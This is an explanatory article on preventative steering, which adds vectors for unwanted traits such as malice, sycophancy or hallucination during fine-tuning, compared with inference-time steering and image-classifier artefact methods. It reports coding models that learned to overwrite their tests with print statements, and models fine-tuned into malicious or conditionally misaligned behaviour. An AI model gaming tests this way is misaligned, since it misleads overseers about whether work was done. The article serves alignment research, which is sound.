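# Adding unwanted concept directions during training to prevent shortcut solutions, and whether the effect lasts

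## Shortcuts, concept directions and steering

Preventative steering is a technique for training language models. Training data often contain something unwanted, such as a bad habit in the example answers or a flaw in the scoring. Developers add a vector that represents the unwanted trait to the model's internal activations during training, then remove it before anyone uses the model. They hope that the weights, which keep the changes made in training, will learn the task without the trait.

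This method could in principle guard against many kinds of unwanted learning, but most of the direct evidence concerns personality traits in models with a few billion parameters (small by current standards) that learned by imitating example answers. There is much less evidence on shortcuts in the stricter sense.

### Three ways to learn the wrong thing

A shortcut solution is a way of scoring well in training without learning what the trainers intended. The classic cases come from image recognition, where one classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately created a similar case by stamping a watermark on photographs of celebrities and training a network to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. The watermark was bold on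 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others, so only 16 of the 800 training photographs broke the pattern.

The network scored 94.0% on its validation photographs, but these had the same flaw, so the score didn't show that it could recognise a smile. On a test set with bold and faint watermarks equally common in both classes, accuracy fell to 51.3%, which is close to chance. In the worst of the four combinations of expression and watermark, it was 7.3%.

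A coding model can also take a shortcut by tampering with its own tests. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The models were allowed to overwrite the tests, though no prompt told them to, and both learned to replace the tests with print statements that cannot fail. This is called reward hacking, a shortcut solution in reinforcement learning where the model earns reward without doing the intended task. More programming problems would not have fixed this, because the same trick works on every problem, whereas more data might have fixed the watermark classifier by providing enough counterexamples to break the correlation it relied on.

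Researchers have focused most on a different case, in which the training data themselves display an unwanted trait and the model acquires it as a general habit. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 4,681 conversations in which harmless questions received malicious answers. In one, the user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolation. They ran the same kind of experiment with sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree with them regardless of the facts. In both experiments, the model also showed the trait on questions outside the training data.

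Such a trait is only loosely a "shortcut", because a model that learns to give malicious answers from malicious examples is doing part of what the examples reward. As with the watermark and the overwritten tests, though, the same training signal teaches the model both something wanted and something unwanted. A remedy that works for traits might also work for overwritten tests, but that would have to be tested separately.

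### Directions in the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each layer reads the list, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. This running list is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIAS* that editing the residual stream changes what the model does, because the model uses it to choose the next token.

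The numbers in the stream are activations. The model computes them afresh for each token it processes, whereas its weights stay fixed until further training changes them.

A list of numbers is also a vector, a point in a space that usually has more than a thousand dimensions. Some concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. For example, in older systems that gave each word a single vector, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews evidence that modern language models also have approximate directions for concepts such as truthfulness, sentiment and the refusal of harmful requests. Braun thinks it is almost certainly false that all or nearly all concepts work this way.

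To find the direction for a trait, researchers compare activations with the trait and activations without it. Grant and colleagues had the model answer the same questions twice, once under the instruction to be an evil assistant and once under the instruction to be a helpful one. They kept the pairs in which a second model, acting as judge, rated the first answer as clearly malicious and the other as not. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each set of answers and subtracted:

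concept direction *v* = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Wu and Tang used the same subtraction, separately for every layer, to get a direction for taking shortcuts. They used 60 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. To check the direction, they measured how far each sentence's activation lay along it in 20 other pairs. The shortcut sentence's activation lay further along in all 20.

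Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the residual stream:

new activation = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the activation before the change and *α* is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength of the steering. A positive coefficient steers towards the behaviour and a negative one steers away from it (*Sweep Less, Steer More*, 2026).

Two invented dimensions are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (4, 3) over sycophantic answers and (1, 2) over plain ones. The concept direction is the difference:

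*v* = (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1)

Now take a token whose activation is (2, 5) and steer it with a coefficient of 2:

(2, 5) + 2 × (3, 1) = (8, 7)

A coefficient of 1 would have moved the activation by exactly the gap between the two averages, so a coefficient of 2 moves it by twice that gap. A coefficient of −2 would have moved it equally far in the opposite direction, to (−4, 3). The activation moves only along *v*. Its position along (−1, 3), which is perpendicular to (3, 1), is the same before and after: −2 + 15 = 13, and −8 + 21 = 13. A coefficient means little without the length of *v*. If *v* were twice as long, a coefficient of 1 would move the activation as far as a coefficient of 2 does here, so equal coefficients in two experiments need not move activations equally far.

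The subtraction captures whatever differs between the two sets of answers, which may include more than the intended concept. Mittal and colleagues built directions for separate workplace values, such as integrity and accountability, by contrasting answers that respected all the values relevant to a situation with answers that violated them. The resulting directions were nearly identical, with cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. They mostly captured a general direction for following the rules. A direction labeled "evil" or "shortcut" may also capture more than that concept, so it needs to be tested for what else it changes.

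### What happens in a training step

Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the model reads a batch of text and assigns a probability to each actual next token. The loss measures how poor these predictions were. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the assigned probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

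The next quantity is the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. The update then moves each weight a little in the direction opposite to its gradient. In the simplest version, with a weight of 0.80, a gradient of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Backpropagation computes gradients for the weights by way of the activations, so it also computes a gradient at each point in the residual stream. This gradient shows how shifting the activation there would raise or lower the loss. Training updates the weights and not the activations, which the model recomputes each time it runs. But if moving the activations further along the "evil" direction would lower the loss, the weight updates will tend to move them that way.

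Fine-tuning is a further round of such steps on a model that already works. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written answers. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory and computation, so a common alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A table of weights *W* is replaced by *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, an adapter of rank 64 (the width of *B*) has 128,000 numbers to train instead of a million. Grant and colleagues used adapters of this rank. One of their runs makes three passes through the 4,681 malicious conversations, with about 440 updates, and takes roughly 15 minutes on one graphics processor. This is a very short training run, which matters when judging whether an effect lasts.

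Reinforcement learning has no written answer to imitate, only a score. Wu and Tang used GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to one prompt and scores them against each other. Each sampled answer is a rollout. Its advantage decides how strongly the update favours or discourages it:

advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

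Wu and Tang gave 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for code that passes all the tests. Suppose four rollouts all compile and one of them passes. The rewards are 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.30. The successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each, so the update makes answers like the successful one more likely and answers like the others less likely. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the group would not have affected the weights.

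The formula doesn't account for how a rollout earned its reward. If the passing rollout had overwritten the tests, its advantage would still be +1.73. On problems too hard for the model to solve honestly, a rollout that cheats may be the only one in its group with a high reward.

### Scoring a trait

Malice and flattery are harder to count than overwritten tests, so researchers have another language model rate them. Grant and colleagues asked the trained model 20 open-ended questions and collected 10 answers to each. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, then rated each answer from 0 to 100 against a written description of the trait. The trait expression score is the average rating over the 200 answers.

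The score is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute measure. When Grant and colleagues had a second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rate the same answers, the trained models ranked in almost the same order, but their "evil" scores were typically about 8 points higher, and in one case almost 32 points higher. Averages also hide how much the answers vary. One model averaged 33.3 for "evil", but 30% of its answers scored 50 or more, and its replies to a single question ranged from 0 to 90. Grant and colleagues rate coherence separately because incoherent answers can also get low "evil" scores. One model, ruined by training with a far too large steering coefficient, printed scraps of programming code and scored 0.

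A more serious gap is that the score covers only the situations in the test. A trait may be absent from answers to ordinary questions but return in certain contexts, a pattern called conditional behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) documents this for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Three common remedies seemed to work under standard tests, but the treated models misbehaved as broadly as untreated ones when a particular cue appeared in the context. Preventative steering was not one of the three, so the finding is not direct evidence against it, but it does mean that a low trait expression score is weak evidence that a trait has gone.

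Subject to those cautions, adding the "evil" direction during training led to a much lower "evil" score than undefended training, meaning training on the malicious conversations with no protective step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.7 after undefended training. Grant and colleagues repeated the run but added the direction to the residual stream throughout training, with a coefficient of 2, and removed it at the end. This model scored 33.3. The difference needs explaining because researchers choose such directions for their ability to bring out the trait when added to a finished model.

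## How an unwanted direction is added during training

Preventative steering adds *αv* to the residual stream in every training step and stops adding it once training ends. Grant and colleagues describe the procedure in enough detail to repeat it. For the "evil" trait, it runs as follows:

1. The model answers a set of questions with and without the trait, as described earlier. The instruction to be evil comes with one of five more detailed instructions.
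2. The researchers keep a pair of answers if the judge model gives the "evil" one at least 50 out of 100 for malice and the other one less than 50.
3. They subtract the average activations of the two sets of answers, which gives one vector per layer.
4. They choose a layer and a steering coefficient *α*. The vector *v* for that layer stays the same from here on.
5. The model reads a batch of training conversations. At the chosen layer, the software replaces *h* with *h* + *αv* at every token, and the later layers work from the new activation.
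6. The software computes the loss and the gradients, then updates the adapter. Neither *v* nor the model's original weights change.
7. Steps 5 and 6 repeat until training ends. The researchers then delete the addition and keep the adapter.

Developers build the vector without using the training conversations, so they can prepare it before looking closely at the data. However, they need to know which trait to guard against and have a prompt that brings it out.

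The addition takes only a few lines of code. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), an audit of the method, adds the vector with a forward hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen layer produces its output and can change that output before the next layer receives it. The vector is never part of the weights, so deleting the hook removes it. With a coefficient of zero, the hook does nothing, and the model trains without the defense. The audit used this as its baseline and raised the coefficient from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25.

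### Choosing a layer and a strength

In their main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Grant and colleagues added the vector to the output of layer 20 of 28, with a coefficient of 2. They added it at every token position, including those in the user's question and the answer. For other models, they chose the layer at the same relative depth.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method in *Inoculation Adapters* to compare it with their own technique. Their main comparison used a fixed vector with a coefficient of 5. The vectors may differ in length, so this push is not necessarily two and a half times as strong as one with a coefficient of 2. They ran the method in nine set-ups, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one, the training answers were in French and recommended reckless behaviour in extreme sports. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without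 becoming harmful in general.

Data of this kind, which teach a wanted habit and an unwanted one together, show what a given strength costs. Grant and colleagues made their own version by rewriting every malicious answer in capital letters. Ideally, the trained model would write in capitals and not be malicious. They trained it at a range of coefficients and measured both habits after removing the vector:

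| Steering coefficient | "Evil" score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

A coefficient of 1 leaves the capitals almost intact but removes only about a third of the malice. At 3 or higher, the model learns little of either. Grant and colleagues chose 2, where the model still learned roughly half of the harmless habit, because this side effect was closest to that of a rival method at the strength they had chosen for it. A coefficient of 2 therefore allows a fair comparison but does not give the strongest protection available. A developer who cared only about malice would choose a higher coefficient and would have to check what else the model had failed to learn.

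### What is left for the weights to learn

A model with a single number shows why the amount matters. Suppose the best fit to the training answers requires a trait level of 3, and the model starts at 0. The vector supplies a fixed amount *s* and the weights supply *w*, so the total is *w* + *s*. Let the loss be half the squared distance from the target:

loss = ½(*w* + *s* − 3)²

The gradient with respect to *w* is *w* + *s* − 3. Training stops changing *w* when the gradient reaches zero, at *w* = 3 − *s*. Removing the vector then leaves the model with *w* alone.

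| Vector (*s*) | Weights after training (3 − *s*) | Total during training | Total after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 3 | −2 |

With no vector, the weights learn the whole trait, which has a size of 3 here. A vector of 2 leaves them 1 to learn, and a vector of 3 leaves nothing. A vector of 5 overshoots by 2, so the gradient starts at 2, and with a step size of 0.1 the first update takes *w* from 0 to −0.2. The next gradient is 1.8, which takes *w* to −0.38, and the updates continue towards −2. Removing the vector then leaves the model with less of the trait than it had before training.

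All four runs end with a total of 3 and a loss of zero, so a developer watching only the training loss could not tell whether the vector was the right size or far too large.

Grant and colleagues describe strong vectors in much the same way, in which the vector supplies more of the trait direction than the model needs to fit the data, and training shifts the model in the opposite direction to compensate. Overshoot is hard to see in the "evil" score because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 0.0 before any fine-tuning and cannot go lower. It is clearer with optimism, where the original model scored 77.7. Training on optimistic answers without the vector raised this to 88.7, while the same training with the optimism vector at a coefficient of 2 lowered it to 67.5, about ten points below the original score. Whether this matters depends on the trait. Few people would object to a less malicious model,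 but a drop in optimism is an unintended change in the model's character.

The activations show overshoot for "evil" as well. Undefended training shifted the model's activations 5.7 units along the "evil" direction from the original model's, while preventative steering left them shifted 7.0 units the opposite way once the vector was removed.

The one-number model does not fully explain this last result. The defended model had moved backwards along the "evil" direction, yet at the same coefficient its malice score still rose from zero to 33.3. If the trait were a single quantity, a model that ended below its starting level should have scored zero again. A plausible explanation is that the adapter changes weights throughout the network, so the layers up to the 20th can learn to write less of *v* into the stream while later layers learn to produce malicious answers from other information. A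 vector at one layer can offset what passes along one direction there, but the data may also teach the trait in other ways. The arithmetic here shows only what one proposed cause of the protection would imply, and identifying the actual causes requires separate evidence.

### When the unwanted thing is a cue

Every example in the malicious training set is malicious, so the same added direction can stand in for the trait throughout. But many shortcuts, such as a watermark or a telltale phrase, appear in only some examples, and they are useful to the model because their presence varies with the correct answer.

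Another small linear model shows the difficulty. It is an illustration and not a finding about language models. Let *c* be 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, with half the examples of each kind. The label, the number the model has to predict, is *βc*. Take *β* = 4, so the label is 4 with the cue and 0 without it. The model multiplies the cue by a weight *w* and adds a bias *b*, a constant that training can also adjust:

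prediction = *wc* + *b*

Undefended training finds *w* = 4 and *b* = 0, so the model relies on the cue completely. Now add a constant *s* to the cue's activation in every example:

prediction = *w*(*c* + *s*) + *b*

Training can still fit the labels perfectly, with *w* = *β* and *b* = −*βs*. For example, if *s* = 1 and *β* = 4, the model receives 1 without the cue and 2 with it. A weight of 4 and a bias of −4 turn these into 0 and 4, as required. The bias cancels the constant, and the weight on the cue is as large as before.

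When the developer removes the constant, the predictions become −4 without the cue and 0 with it. Both are wrong by the same amount, but the gap between them is still 4, so the model depends on the cue exactly as much as it would have without the intervention.

This result depends on the bias. Without it, the best-fitting weight in the same example would be 1.6, and the constant would seem to have cut the model's reliance on the cue by more than half. Large networks usually have many ways to produce a constant offset, so it would be unwise to count on such a reduction in them.

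This agrees with the one-number model, which had to learn a constant. In both cases, a constant vector changes the constant part of what the model learns. It doesn't change how strongly the model responds to differences between examples.

Random additions do. In each example, add a number *r* drawn independently of both the cue and the label. The model now receives *c* + *r*. The best-fitting weight in a linear model with a bias is the covariance between input and label (how far the two vary together) divided by the variance of the input (how widely it spreads around its average). Because *r* is independent of the label, it adds nothing to the covariance, which remains *β* Var(*c*). It does add to the variance of the input, which becomes Var(*c*) + Var(*r*). So:

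*w* = *β* · Var(*c*) ÷ (Var(*c*) + Var(*r*))

A cue present in half the examples has a variance of 0.25. If *r* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is also 0.25 and the weight falls from 4 to 2. If *r* is instead 0 or 3, its variance is 2.25 and the weight falls to 0.4. If *r* is constant, its variance is 0 and the formula gives the full weight *β*.

The weight falls because a high reading is no longer reliable evidence that the cue was present. Statisticians call this effect regression dilution, where noise in a measurement makes its relationship to an outcome look weaker. The model in this example has no other feature to use, so its predictions get worse. The approach is useful when the data also contain a legitimate feature that the model can learn instead, such as the shape of a smiling mouth.

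Grant and colleagues and Riché and colleagues both held the vector constant during training. If language models behaved like this linear model, their method would work well against a trait that runs through all the training answers but do little against a cue that marks only some of them. The comparison may not hold exactly. For example, transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so a large constant makes other differences in the stream relatively smaller. Still, success against a trait like malice doesn't show that the method would work against a shortcut that functions like a watermark.

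### Random addition in image classifiers

Researchers working on images tried random addition several years before preventative steering. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) addresses artefacts, which are incidental features, such as watermarks, that appear mainly in pictures of one class. Its method, Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC), spreads the artefact across all classes during further training, so that its presence no longer indicates any one class.

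Anders and colleagues introduce the idea with a simple classifier that separates two groups of points, A and B, by height. Some points in A carry an artefact that shifts them to the right. Training on these points tilts the dividing line, because being further right has become evidence for group A. They then take the average of the shifted points in A, subtract the average of the unshifted ones, and add this difference to some points in B. The same subtraction produces a concept direction in a language model. When training continues on the altered points, the line returns almost to where it would have been without the artefact.

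Anders and colleagues' first test on images used handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they trained a network on data in which 20% of the examples of that digit, and none of the other digits, had a distinctive colour. The networks scored about 99% on test data coloured in the same way. When the researchers coloured every test image, some networks were only slightly affected, but others fell to about 10% because they gave the same answer for every image. The researchers then continued training the networks with 20% of the examples of every digit coloured. Afterwards, all the networks scored nearly as well when every test image was coloured as they did on the ordinary test set.

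That experiment changed the pictures themselves. So did a second one, on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. Here the artefacts had got into the data by accident. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned an existing classifier for ten passes through a subset of 100 classes, pasting the artefact into some of the training images, and compared it with a copy that had the same fine-tuning on unaltered images. They then tested both on photographs that all contained the artefact. The results were mixed:

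- Chinese characters printed across photographs of cartons caused clearly fewer errors after A-ClArC.
- A jigsaw pattern, which for many pictures in the "jigsaw puzzle" class was the only defining feature, made the comparison model's accuracy collapse. The treated model recovered to about 50%.
- A small watermark in the corner of the carton photographs, and another on pictures of garbage trucks, had little effect on either model, so there was little for the method to repair.

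The version closest to preventative steering works on activations. Anders and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish activations from images with and without the artefact, and used the classifier's weights as the artefact's direction. During fine-tuning, there was a 50% chance that the activations at one layer would be replaced with an equal mix of the original activations and this direction. Because this is blending rather than pure addition, the formula for *w* explains the principle but does not predict the size of the effect.

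The experiments covered four artefacts, with each artefact's direction added at the input or at one of two deeper layers. On ordinary photographs, the treated models were as accurate as the comparison models. When the artefact's direction was present in every test image, the treated models did far better for all four artefacts, and at the best layer they were nearly as accurate as on ordinary photographs. The best layer depended on the artefact. Adding the direction at the input worked best for the jigsaw pattern, which is easy to describe in pixels, while the deepest of the three layers worked best for the mannequin heads that often appear in photographs of stoles (a kind of shawl).

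Anders and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this test. They put the artefact into the test data with the same vector they had used in training, so good results show that the model had learned to ignore that vector, but not that the vector represented the artefact. They therefore also made heatmaps of which parts of a picture influenced the decision. The artefact's influence fell for the jigsaw pattern, the mannequin heads and a grey border around photographs of mountain bikes. It did not fall across the whole of a coloured pattern on ocarinas, a kind of small flute, although the accuracy figures looked just as good.

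A-ClArC also differs from preventative steering in which weights may change. Anders and colleagues freeze every layer up to the one where they add the direction, and train only the later layers. Delzer and Bender, writing about a closely related method, explain that if the earlier layers can change, they may learn to represent the artefact along a new direction. The old vector would then no longer match it, and the later layers could use the artefact as before.

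Preventative steering as implemented by Grant and colleagues has no such safeguard, because their adapter trains layers both before and after the point where the vector is added. This may help when the trait is constant, since the earlier layers can respond to the vector by writing less of the trait into the residual stream. But if the vector represents a cue that varies between examples, the same response may let the model get around the defence. Freezing the earlier layers would block this route, but it would also leave the model less room to learn the task.

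Delzer and Bender did not test A-ClArC in their 2026 reproducibility study, so the study does not provide independent confirmation of it. They tested only P-ClArC, a related method that removes the artefact instead of adding it, and regarded the two as almost identical in concept. They also pointed out that some of their unwanted features, such as a person's gender or the colour cast of a microscope image, have no natural "absent" state, which makes the distinction between adding and removing less clear.

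The original A-ClArC algorithm from Anders and colleagues applies the artefact at random, with a probability the user chooses. Delzer and Bender instead describe projecting it onto every image, which sets all activations to the same level along the artefact's direction. This differs from adding a constant, although both operations treat every example alike. If two images have levels of 0 and 1, adding 2 gives 2 and 3, which preserves the difference between them. Setting both to 2 removes that difference, so later layers cannot use the direction to distinguish the images.

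P-ClArC erases the difference in the same way, but sets the level to the average of images without the artefact. When the labels correctly marked which images contained the unwanted feature, P-ClArC raised average accuracy across the four groups in all nine versions of the datasets that Delzer and Bender tried, though sometimes by only one or two percentage points. On the watermarked photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, the average rose from 51.3% to 65.9%, and accuracy in the worst group rose from 7.3% to 27.6%. The watermark still misled the classifier on most of the pictures in that group. These results support the idea of making a cue uninformative, but they are not direct evidence about random addition. The evidence for that here is still the original experiments on images.

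## How this differs from steering a finished model

Preventative steering uses the same vectors as inference-time steering. Inference-time steering changes a finished model's activations while it generates text, without changing its weights. To suppress a trait in a finished model, developers subtract the vector they would have added during training.

| | Inference-time steering | Preventative steering |
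|---|---|---|
| Change to the activations | *h* − *αv* | *h* + *αv* |
| When the vector is present | Whenever the model generates text | Only during training |
| What changes | Passing activations | Weights |
| What runs at deployment | The model and a hook that subtracts the vector | The model alone |
| How to adjust or withdraw it | Change *α* or delete the hook | Train again |
| When developers must know the trait | Before the answers they want to correct | Before the training they want to protect |

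Steering a finished model to remove a trait means subtracting the trait's vector, because the model already has the trait. The training method adds the vector instead, so that the vector supplies the trait and the weights don't have to.

In the one-number model from the previous section, preventative steering and inference-time steering give identical results. Undefended training left the weights with a trait level of 3. Subtracting a vector of 2 from that model gives 1, and training with a vector of 2 also left the weights at 1. A vector of 5 gives −2 either way. The same holds in more dimensions if activations add up and training fits the data exactly. If fitting the data requires an activation *t*, preventative steering leaves weights that produce *t* − *αv*, while inference-time steering subtracts *αv* from the *t* that the undefended weights produce.

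Each layer of a real network transforms activations in ways that depend on their size and on each other, so a shift at one layer can have quite different effects in later ones. When developers steer a finished model, the later layers receive activations they weren't trained to handle. With preventative steering, the weights can adapt while the vector is present, and the deployed model runs without steering. But removing the vector also takes away something that was present throughout fine-tuning, so we can't tell from this argument alone which method does less damage.

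### Running, adjusting and timing the intervention

Saving computation at deployment is a poor reason to choose preventative steering, because applying a vector to a finished model takes very little computation. The residual stream of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model holds 3,584 numbers per token, so adding a vector at one layer takes 3,584 additions per token, compared with more than ten billion arithmetic operations in the rest of the model. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports negligible delay from fixed vectors on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

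Steering a finished model requires control over the software that runs it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that steering needs access to a model's internals, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use it. If the model is open, anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the steering code. Preventative steering happens during training, so whatever protection it provides is already in the weights. Developers can also write some kinds of steering into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows how to do this for projecting a direction out, and according to *Why Steering Works* (2026), adding a constant vector amounts to changing a bias term. Many models, however, have no bias term at the relevant place.

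Inference-time steering is easier to change than preventative steering. If a vector turns out to harm answers to medical questions, a developer can weaken it for those questions or delete the hook and get the original model back exactly. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this reversibility as one of its advantages over fine-tuning. The paper also reports that developers typically sample hundreds of steered answers per vector to choose a coefficient, because a strength that suits one vector may not suit another. Preventative steering needs a similar search, but each trial is a training run, and the coefficient is fixed once training ends. Deleting the adapter would restore the original model, but would remove what it had learned about the task as well as the defence.

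Inference-time steering can also deal with a problem that nobody foresaw during training. Herbster and colleagues extracted an honesty direction from the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used it to steer a version fine-tuned on risky financial data. The fine-tuning had lowered the model's honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. The original model's direction still worked on the fine-tuned version, raising the score to 79.4% with the better of two steering methods.

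Repairs of this kind are sometimes less effective. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that Gemma3-4B, a small model that handles images and text, had a misalignment score of 70.7 after narrow fine-tuning. The steering vector was the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompts. Subtracting it lowered the score to 50.4 at best, while further fine-tuning on harmless data lowered it to 40.8.

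Developers who discover a trait after training can still use preventative steering, but they need another training run. Grant and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be malicious, then continued training on the same malicious conversations with the "evil" vector added. The resulting model scored 61.0 points lower for malice than a model that had the same extra training without the vector. Reinforcement learning also makes the distinction between steering during training and steering a finished model less clear, because the model generates answers during training and developers can suppress a direction while it does so.

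### Subtracting the vector again at a later layer

Inference-time steering has no effect on the next conversation once a developer deletes the hook that adds the steering vector. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) asked what happens if the vector is removed while the model is still processing the same token.

Their tests used simple word tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a new word. In the shuffled version, the same ten answers appeared next to the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. To build a steering vector, the researchers found a few attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that strongly influenced the answer, and averaged their outputs over 45 prompts with correct examples. Adding this vector at an early layer,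 at the last token of a shuffled prompt, moved the model towards the right answer.

They then added the vector as before and subtracted the same vector at a later layer. Let *F*(*h*) be everything that the layers in between add to the stream when they start from *h*. Without steering, the stream reaches the later layer as *h* + *F*(*h*). With steering, it arrives as *h* + *v* + *F*(*h* + *v*), and subtracting *v* leaves *h* + *F*(*h* + *v*). The difference from the unsteered model is now:

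*F*(*h* + *v*) − *F*(*h*)

This is the part of the change that the intervening layers produced in response to the vector. If those layers had already turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, this part alone would be enough to preserve the effect of steering.

In tests of seven vectors in each of two models, subtracting the vector early eliminated its task-specific effect in all 14 cases. Much of the effect survived only when the researchers delayed the subtraction until somewhere between blocks 22 and 24 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, or between blocks 18 and 25 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. At those depths, comparison vectors that did not represent the task could also affect the answer, so the surviving effect is weak evidence that the model had formed a separate representation of the task.

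The effective vectors were also much larger than ordinary changes in activation. In a closer study of one task per model, Shih and colleagues measured how far activations moved when they replaced shuffled examples with correct ones. The steering vector was 77 times as long as the median movement in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shrank it to the natural size, it had almost no effect. Vectors this large lend some support to the worry that later layers receive activations unlike those in training.

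Shih and colleagues tested word tasks, not traits like malice, and steered only one token. They also chose the layers and strengths because steering worked well with them. Within those limits, inference-time steering mostly depended on the vector remaining in the residual stream through most of the network.

A steering vector's influence can carry over from one token to the next. Bao and colleagues trained vectors that act on only a few tokens in the prompt. These still steered the answer, mainly because a transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and uses them when it produces later ones. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, the vectors outperformed ones applied to every token. So a developer may not have to keep adding a vector throughout an answer if its effects remain in those stored results.

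With preventative steering, the deployed model contains neither the vector nor any stored trace of it. Any remaining protection must come from what the model's weights learned while the vector was applied during training.

### Learning facts without learning to hallucinate

The most direct comparison of the two methods comes from experiments that researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program published in September 2025. The experiments aimed to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct facts that could not have been in its original training data. A model can fit such data by learning the facts, but it can also start to hallucinate more, stating things it has no basis for. This is closer to a shortcut than the "evil" experiments were, because the training answers are true and hallucinating is only one possible way of learning to produce them.

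The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and rephrase each as 20 question-and-answer conversations, for a total of 20,000 training conversations. They tested each fact with a new wording of the question, and measured hallucination separately with 20 other questions, sampling 10 answers to each. The original model scored about 20 out of 100 for hallucination.

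They tried both kinds of steering at a range of strengths, applying the vectors at every layer. The comparison below uses the coefficient at which each method brought hallucination back to its original level:

| Condition | Steering coefficient | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | About 6% |
| Undefended training | None | 93% |
| Undefended training, then inference-time steering | 2.0 | 37% |
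| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

The original model got some answers right because a few of the events could be predicted from earlier ones. Training raised accuracy by 87 percentage points. Preventative steering kept 73 of those points, compared with 31 for inference-time steering. The test had 1,000 questions, so chance variation in the questions cannot plausibly explain such a large gap, although repeating the training might give somewhat different figures.

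The researchers also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Inference-time steering lowered the scores substantially, while preventative steering preserved them at every strength tested.

These results clearly differ from the additive model, in which the two methods would have needed the same coefficient and done the same damage. They also suggest that the accuracy lost under inference-time steering is not due to forgetting. The weights still contain everything they learned in undefended training, and removing the vector would bring accuracy back to 93%. A plausible explanation is that steering against hallucination also makes the model less likely to state recently learned facts, which resemble guesses in being unfamiliar. The 14 points lost with preventative steering cannot be recovered by removing a vector, because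 none is applied after training.

The comparison holds hallucination at the same level, so it is good evidence that preventative steering caused less unintended damage in this case. But it covers only one small model and one trait, and the competing method was the least selective kind of inference-time steering, which applies the same subtraction everywhere.

Other experiments have found preventative steering much less effective against hallucination. Grant and colleagues used training data that openly displayed the trait, and they added the vector at one layer instead of all of them. The vector lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Either difference might explain the weaker result. Training on true facts may push the model toward hallucination less than training on invented ones, and one layer may be too few to supply the trait. The fact-learning experiment therefore does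 not establish that a coefficient of 1.25 would control hallucination elsewhere.

### When the training data are harmless

Developers often won't know whether their data contain an unwanted trait, so it also matters how the vector affects training on data without one. The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of medical answers. One contained mistakes and was known to encourage unwanted traits, one contained normal answers, and one contained answers the model had generated itself. They repeated the training with vectors for malice, sycophancy and hallucination, again at every layer and at a range of strengths.

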